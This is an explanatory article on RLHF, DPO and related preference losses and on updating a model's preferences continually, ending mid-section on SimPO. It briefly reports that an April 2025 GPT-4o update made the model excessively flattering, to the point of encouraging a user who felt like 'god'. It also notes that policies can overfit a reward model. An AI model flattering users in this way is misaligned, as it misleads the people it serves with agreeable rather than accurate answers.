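# Direct preference optimisation and other RL-free alignment methods, and their use for updating preferences continually

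## How language models are trained on human preferences

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but rather poor at answering people. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to John McCain, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers made by training the same model further, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

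Part of that further training uses human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model is then trained to make responses like the better one more likely. In the original procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to favour responses that score well. Researchers developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language. Since 2023, many developers have replaced the reinforcement learning (RL) stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method, which trains the model on the comparisons using a single loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. With either approach, new preferences keep arriving after the first round of training, and training on them can weaken what the model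 learned from earlier ones.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In RL terms, the model is a policy. Training on preferences changes this distribution using preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

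A pair records which response won, but not by how much, and people often disagree about the winner. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. The contractors who labelled its training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To get from such noisy verdicts to a score for each response, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

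P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is a response's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen response has a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the chosen response should win about 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. (Two people who each pick the better response 73% of the time agree with each other only about 61% of the time. If the model holds, the InstructGPT contractors were mostly judging pairs with gaps somewhat larger than 1.)

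The model assumes that a single number captures how good a response is. When two groups want opposite things, it can only give a compromise score. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

### The RLHF pipeline

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps that later researchers treat as the standard recipe. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them.

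The second step produces a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. OpenAI replaced the fine-tuned model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then trained the model to minimise −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and rises to 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' rankings and tested them on the others', the models correctly predicted only about 70% of the preferences.

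The third step is the RL itself. It used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the following quantity:

expected reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from step one. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this direction, it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. A larger beta penalises the policy more for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so that response loses 0.3 points of reward with beta at 0.1. With beta at 1 it loses 3 points, which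 is more than many responses could make up with a higher reward score.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that illustrates the first reason. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

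Preference training uses RL because a response is a string of discrete choices, and the reward cannot be differentiated through them as ordinary training requires. RL algorithms get around this by sampling responses and raising the probability of those that earn a higher reward than expected. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network, called the value network, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. OpenAI initialised it from the reward model. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, doesn't use a value network. It samples several responses to the same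 prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so GRPO pushes the probability of the last response up and the first down, and the middle two produce no push either way.

| Network | Role | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; training changes it | Yes | Yes |
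| Reference model | Frozen; anchors the KL penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Frozen; scores the responses | Yes | Yes, unless a rule can check the answers |
| Value network | Predicts the reward to come; learns alongside the policy | Yes | No |

GRPO does not use a value network, which saves the memory that this large network would take up. Developers also do not have to train one, a task for which Lambert notes that research has not established best practices. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt.

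### On-policy and offline data

In both algorithms the policy learns from its own current output, which is called on-policy data. In the third step of InstructGPT's training, for example, the policy answered a customer's prompt and the reward model scored the answer. That answer was on-policy at the time, but after enough updates it would be out of date, because the policy would no longer write it with the same probability.

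Offline data are responses fixed before training begins, often written by people or other models. For example, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, took the chosen responses in its preference data from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so neither response in a pair came from Olmo. Such data are easy to store and reuse. But they may consist of responses the policy would hardly ever write, in which case training gives it little feedback on the responses it does write.

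Lambert points out that researchers who work on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely than these definitions, to describe data from the same model just before preference training started. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons would qualify in that sense, since the responses came mainly from the fine-tuned models of step one. In the strict sense, the comparisons were already offline by the time a policy trained on them.

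### Why preferences need updating

No set of preference comparisons stays adequate for long. InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of about 40 contractors, using prompts that were more than 96% English. If a developer deploys such a model in medicine or in another language, it will receive kinds of requests for which nobody has compared responses.

Developers also add objectives. During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Closing this gap takes new comparisons, and developers want to do it without losing the helpfulness the model has already learned. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, observe that developers collect data for different objectives under different labelling rules and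 for different kinds of tasks. Developers therefore need to be able to add an objective without starting again.

Some failures appear only once people use a model. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. It warmly encouraged one user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to preference data that favour supportive answers over accurate ones. If so, the natural fix is to change the preference data.

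Rules and norms change as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, which lags behind the user's actual values. Social conditions drift slowly and sometimes jump. When the assistants' influence is strong and does not adapt, they hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances, which the paper calls value lock-in. This result depends on the assumptions of a mathematical model, and it concerns assistants that adapt to individual users more than retraining. It supports the general case for updating, but not any particular method.

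Repeating the whole pipeline for every such change would be slow and expensive. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps could be repeated indefinitely, and Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, is therefore a little unfair in describing traditional RLHF as a single pass over a fixed dataset. But repeated rounds mostly train the model toward the same target with fresher data, while a sequential preference update, meaning further preference training of an already aligned model on new preference data, may train it toward a different one.

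Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model loses good behaviour that nobody meant to remove, from alignment conflict, in which two norms cannot both hold. If a company decides that its model should now discuss a topic it used to refuse, a lower score on the old refusal test shows that the update worked rather than that it damaged the model.

### Two senses of stability

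Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks when training moves on to new ones. Milder losses are also common. People who call a training method "stable" may mean that it avoids these losses, but the word has other meanings too.

Training stability means that a run improves steadily and gives similar results across settings and random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine details like the order of the data. Some variation is normal. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and then several seeds for the best few settings. Retention means that the model keeps its earlier preferences and abilities after the run.

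InstructGPT's RL stage did what OpenAI wanted, and contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But without a further remedy, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. This happened despite the KL penalty, which measures departures from the reference model only on the training prompts, and few of those prompts involved such tasks. Training can also weaken preferences a model learned earlier. In one experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, a model lost some of its earlier training in helpfulness as it learned to be more harmless.

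Training can also be unstable while retention is good. For example, five runs that differ only in their seed might end with very different scores on the new preferences, though none of them loses anything the model could do before. RL has something of a reputation for this. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", while Lambert reports that Tülu 3 went through a final stage of RL on mathematics prompts alone and kept its other abilities.

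One standard measure of retention is backward transfer (BWT), the average change in performance on earlier tasks that later training causes. For T tasks learned in order, with a(i, j) standing for performance on task j after training on task i, Chen and colleagues define it as

BWT = [the sum of a(T, i) − a(i, i) for i from 1 to T − 1] / (T − 1)

Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Suppose a model learns three preferences in turn. Between the end of each preference's own stage and the end of all three, accuracy on the first falls from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on the second rises from 68% to 72%. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, (−8 + 4) / 2 = −2 percentage points. The average is small because the gain on the second preference offsets half of the considerable loss on the first.

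A simple defence is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier stages into later training. OpenAI used a version of it for InstructGPT. During RL, the team also trained the model on text from its original pretraining, which greatly reduced the drops in standard test scores without lowering the contractors' ratings. Replay requires keeping the old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

Much of the research on sequential updates also uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), mainly because it takes less memory and computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA update to it trains two matrices with a total of about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Removing the update restores the original model exactly. But while the update is in place, the model's behaviour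 depends on the original and added weights together, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model retains what it learned earlier. The results of Bhandari and colleagues, who used LoRA throughout, illustrate this.

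## Direct preference optimisation and what it replaces

The last stage of RLHF searches by trial and error for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Earlier researchers had derived a formula for that policy, but it contains a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the sum cancels out in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, and they based DPO on this result.

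### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt x, and write y for a response, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. RLHF maximises the average, over responses sampled from π, of

r(x, y) − beta × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −beta turns this into a minimisation: the best policy has the lowest average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/beta. Now define a new distribution,

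π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

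Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/beta) gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With beta at 0.1, the same rewards put 99.99% of the probability on the third response.

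With three responses, Z takes a few seconds to work out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + beta × log Z(x)

In the example, the third response has a log-ratio of 0.97 and log Z is 1.03, which add up to its reward of 2. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z term, and the subtraction removes it:

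P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(beta × log[π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − beta × log[π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This equation links people's choices to the best policy without mentioning a reward. DPO puts the policy being trained in the place of π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(margin)

margin = beta × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − beta × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

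and training minimises its average over the dataset. It is the same loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, with beta times a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. That quantity is the response's implicit reward, and the margin is the gap between two implicit rewards. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses, if one replaces Bradley–Terry with its generalisation to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model.

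Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be replaced by one of this form without changing people's predicted choices or the best policy. Adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt changes neither, so rewards that differ only by such a bonus are interchangeable. Each set of interchangeable rewards contains exactly one with Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and that reward equals beta times the log-ratio of its own best policy to the reference model. The proof assumes that beta is positive, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the policy can be any distribution over responses.

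### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−beta × sigmoid(−margin) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

A step against this gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor sigmoid(−margin) sets the size of the push. It is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the labeller would have picked the other response, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly count most. (The appendix of the paper prints this factor with its sign reversed, which would put the most weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The main text has it right.)

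Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is 0, every loss is 0.693 and every weight is 0.5. Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen response of a pair has gained 2 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 3. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the loss is −log sigmoid(0.5) = 0.474, and the weight is sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.378. If the chosen response had instead lost 2 nats and the rejected one had gained 3, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight 0.622.

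Beta controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, though the DPO loss contains no such penalty. The weight on a pair's gradient falls to 0.05 only when the margin reaches about 2.9. The margin is beta times the shift, relative to the reference model, in the log-probability gap between the two responses, so reaching 2.9 takes a shift of 29 nats when beta is 0.1 and 2.9 nats when beta is 1. A larger beta therefore makes the gradient shrink sooner, while the policy is still close to the reference model.

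The weighting seems to matter in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the weighting, and found that this could make the model degenerate.

The margin measures changes from the reference model, so a policy can have a low loss and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, the 5-nat shift in the example still leaves that response about 7 times as likely as the chosen one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses can lose probability while the margin grows, which is a training stability problem.

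### What DPO replaces and what it keeps

| Component | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate network | Implicit in the policy |
| Value network | Yes | No |
| Sampling during training | Yes | No |
| Preference pairs | Train the reward model | Train the policy |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | Anchors the implicit reward |
| Beta | Scales the KL penalty | Scales the margin |
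| Bradley–Terry assumption | In the reward model's loss | In the policy's loss |

PPO uses four networks, while DPO uses two. Because DPO trains on responses fixed in advance, developers can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them, and train with only one network in memory.

One disadvantage of DPO is that it learns only from labelled pairs, whereas PPO can use prompts for which nobody has compared responses, as it did when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Another is that DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, which developers could use to grade new responses or filter data.

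The DPO derivation works for any reference model, but the standard recipe uses pairs of responses generated by the reference model itself. Developers often reuse public datasets instead. For a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the chosen responses, then used the result as the reference model so that it would be closer to the data.

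### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

People often describe DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF, and the derivation does support this under four conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy network can express the best policy, and the reward model in RLHF can express the true reward.
- The pairs cover the responses that matter.
- There are enough pairs, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

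None of these holds exactly for a real language model, and they fail in different ways.

Wills and colleagues study preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each figure corresponds to a score gap of 1, so A must score 2 more than C and should win 88% of comparisons with it. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though A is still clearly the best and C the worst. When the three pairs are equally common, the best available scores predict about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

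Their measure of this misfit, the triangle-curl, uses log-odds (the score gap that would produce a given percentage). It adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, squares the sum, and averages the result over random triples of responses. Here the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues show that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by at most the sum of two terms, one for the network's limits and one for the triangle-curl. Under further assumptions, the excess is also at least a fixed positive multiple of the triangle-curl, so a bigger network shrinks only the first term.

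It is less clear how much this harms the policy. The paper also bounds the number of pairs on which the policy moves the wrong way, but the bound is loose. In the example above, it allows a loss of up to 15 percentage points in accuracy, but the actual loss is zero because the scores still put A, B and C in the right order. More importantly, RLHF usually makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption when it fits the reward model, so a failure of the assumption is a reason to doubt both methods and gives little reason to expect them to differ.

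The limits of the policy network are a better reason. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case in which DPO reverses a preference even with unlimited, perfectly clean data. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, but the policy has a single adjustable number, which either raises A's probability and lowers B's or does the reverse. Suppose most of the pairs compare A with C. A usually wins, and the policy can fit these pairs only by raising A's probability, which lowers that of B, the best response. With beta at 10 and almost all pairs comparing A with C, the policy ends at about 37% for A, 30% for B and 33% for C, and its average reward falls from 2 to 1.97.

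RLHF would avoid this. Its reward model learns that B is best if each kind of pair appears often enough, and the RL stage then raises B. DPO would also move the policy in the right direction with a more even mix of pairs. If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, A–C pairs must outnumber each of them by about 3.65 to 1 before the policy moves the wrong way.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so this case shows a possible mechanism but not how often it operates. The paper's general analysis also assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, while developers often use 0.1. Still, some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number for each response in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset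 and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 25%, the DPO version 27% and the AuxDPO version 39%. When they trained on questions from the same benchmark, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 47% and AuxDPO at 52%.

The reward model can be the weak part instead. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data, perfect optimisation and preferences that follow Bradley–Terry. They judge a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

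| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Both reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

Shi and colleagues then tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, DPO did better. DPO also did better when they weakened both, apparently because their reward model was very weak. These tests used an online version of DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy as it trains. They prove that such sampling does not always close the gap between DPO and RLHF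 when the policy network is the limiting factor.

They also argue that the policy is more likely to fall short than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to give the first token the right probability, which depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely the reference model is to write it. A network of the same size therefore has a harder task in DPO than in reward modelling.

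Coverage matters because the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data compare only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same loss as one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, since each makes the first response three times as likely as the second. The second policy almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. In RLHF, the KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference model is 1.39, compared with 0.10 for the first. This protection is only partial, because the reward model has no data on the third response either and might score it too highly.

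Gopalan and colleagues discuss a 2024 argument by Song and colleagues that DPO needs a strong form of coverage. Under this condition, no policy the network can express makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. The three-response case meets the condition with a limit of 3, but DPO still fails there, so good coverage does not guarantee that DPO will work when the policy network is too limited.

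The remaining condition concerns the amount of data and the optimisation. Most pairs have only one label, so the data look as if the chosen response always wins. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, and no finite margin minimises it. This overfitting problem motivated a later loss called IPO. In practice, the result depends on when developers stop training as well as on beta.

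Small datasets may also hurt DPO more than reward modelling. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can take advantage of this, and its squared error shrinks roughly as k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs. DPO has to learn probabilities that mix the few relevant features with the reference model's tendencies, and its error cannot shrink faster than about d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69 and d is 1,000. The constants are unknown and the task is artificial, but when trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a real safety dataset, a separate reward model also learned the preferences better than DPO did, and its advantage appeared as the data became scarcer.

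### Implicit and separate reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared separate reward models with implicit ones directly. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so the only difference was how the reward was computed. A separate reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each kind of reward ranked the chosen response first.

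| Training data | Test data | Separate | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

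Implicit rewards do worse than separate reward models when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. In a smaller experiment that isolated this effect, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so training had made them rank paraphrases backwards.

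This happens because a language model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others, which can include its synonyms. Training the model to output "yes" can therefore lower the implicit reward of "certainly". A separate reward model has no such competition between tokens, so if it represents two responses similarly, raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

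Razin and colleagues also rule out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit reward models perform worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward models recognised 99.3% of the test cases, slightly more than the separate reward models did, but produced no valid routes.

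The chat-trained models tested on mathematics and code are a large exception, with implicit rewards about 10 points more accurate. Implicit rewards are therefore not worse in general. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the exception open. A policy's accuracy at ranking responses from other sources is also an imperfect guide to how good its own responses are.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, come closer to measuring the effect on the policy. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to label a set of dialogue pairs, then trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters with either ordinary DPO or iterative DPO. Iterative DPO first trains a separate reward model on the same pairs, then repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, uses the reward model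 to pick the best and worst, and runs DPO on those.

Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes, although it used no additional human-style labels. The separate reward model estimated the true preference probabilities better than the implicit one and ranked newly generated responses more accurately. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward model, because iterative DPO also trains on the policy's own responses, which Zhang and colleagues accept probably helps too. But their own method, DP3O, uses no new responses. It trains a separate reward model, then runs DPO on the original pairs with that model's estimated probabilities in place of all-or-nothing labels. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. This is fairly good evidence that DPO loses something useful by skipping the separate reward model.

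### How developers use DPO

Developers now mostly use DPO as one of several training stages. A common sequence, which Tülu 3 followed, is SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks whose answers a rule can check. Comparisons between DPO and PPO have given mixed results, so neither has displaced the other.

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes in detail the DPO stage used to train the Jais 2 models, a family of Arabic and English models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team first ran SFT on more than 20 million examples, but adding more such data eventually stopped improving the models' ability to follow complex instructions. The team then ran DPO on over 200,000 preference pairs covering conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. To make the pairs, they rewrote prompts from public preference datasets and generated answers with their own model. A stronger model then criticised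 each answer and wrote a preferred one.

So the rejected responses came from roughly the model being trained, the chosen ones came from elsewhere, and the preferences came from a machine. After trying various settings, the team chose a beta of 0.1, the same default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The team's learning rate, 0.00004, was 40 times the original default. The team credits DPO with improving instruction following in both languages.

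*Jais 2* uses DPO as the final stage of training, with no RL after it. The paper's introduction lists GRPO alongside DPO, but according to a later footnote, the team tried GRPO and did not use it in the released models.

DPO can also change a model that someone else has already aligned, with little compute. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) applies it to existing chat models to make their answers fit Arab culture better. On multiple-choice questions, an older 7-billion-parameter Jais model gained 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the preference data and the language of the test. Another model gained 0 to 5.3 points. On written answers, KTO, a related method, gave one of the models its best Arabic score and DPO gave another its best, but no method helped every model in both languages.

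## Other preference losses that need no reinforcement learning

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of losses that, like DPO, train the policy directly on recorded judgements. Some accept different feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single response. Others drop the reference model or limit how far training separates the two responses in a pair. With careful tuning, the differences in benchmark scores have mostly been small, but these design choices could matter more when developers repeatedly train the same model on new preferences.

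### Two earlier ranking losses

The idea of skipping RL is slightly older than DPO. *RRHF* (2023) and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, both train the policy to give the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, write the SLiC-HF loss for one pair as

loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ × log π(chosen)

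The first term is zero whenever the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by at least δ nats. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, weighted by λ. RRHF has the same structure, but sets δ to zero and uses the average log-probability per token.

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts. It clearly improved on SFT and was competitive with PPO. It could also learn from human feedback on a different model's responses.

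### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

The DPO loss never switches off. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can make the reference model irrelevant. Its general objective is to maximise the average of some function of a response's chance of beating an alternative, minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO correspond to using the log-odds as that function. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

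If one response is always preferred to another, Bradley–Terry can only represent this with an infinite gap between their scores. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of beta, because the KL penalty is finite. For example, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability, dropping one adds a penalty of only beta × 0.69, which cannot outweigh an infinite reward. In training, DPO keeps widening the gap between the responses, and the reference model has less and less influence.

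Preferences often look certain even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and most pairs have only one label, which cannot show disagreement.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model should also learn infinite scores. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the data and its scores stay moderate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. They also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, provided that some finite set of scores fits the data best, which isn't the case when one response always wins.

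Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the chance of winning itself in place of its log-odds. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. For one pair, the loss is

loss = (gap − 1/(2 × beta))²

The gap is DPO's margin divided by beta, so IPO trains every pair towards a margin of 0.5. The factor of 2 appears because each pair is counted in both orders, once with a target of 1/beta and once with a target of 0, and the best fit is halfway between them. If 80% of many labels for a pair favour the same response, the best margin is 0.3 under IPO and 1.39 under DPO. If the labels are unanimous, the best margin is 0.5 under IPO and infinite under DPO.

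Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on toy problems with no prompts and only a few possible responses. In one, the data contained a single comparison for each pair of three responses, and these comparisons formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every beta they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. They did not train a language model. Developers usually stop training a real one long before DPO reaches this extreme, so the argument shows a tendency but not how much harm it does in practice.

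IPO's finite target should be useful when developers replay old pairs. Each replay widens a pair's margin a little more under DPO, while IPO simply returns the margin to 0.5 if later training has moved it. The IPO experiments did not test this inference, and it assumes that the reference model stays the same. If developers replace the reference model with the latest policy before every update, the gap starts again from zero, and IPO will push the same pair apart by another 1/(2 × beta) nats each time.

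### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. Meng and colleagues use the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [log π(chosen) / n_chosen − log π(rejected) / n_rejected] − γ)

where n is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a target for the difference between the two rewards.

This is partly because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response still had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

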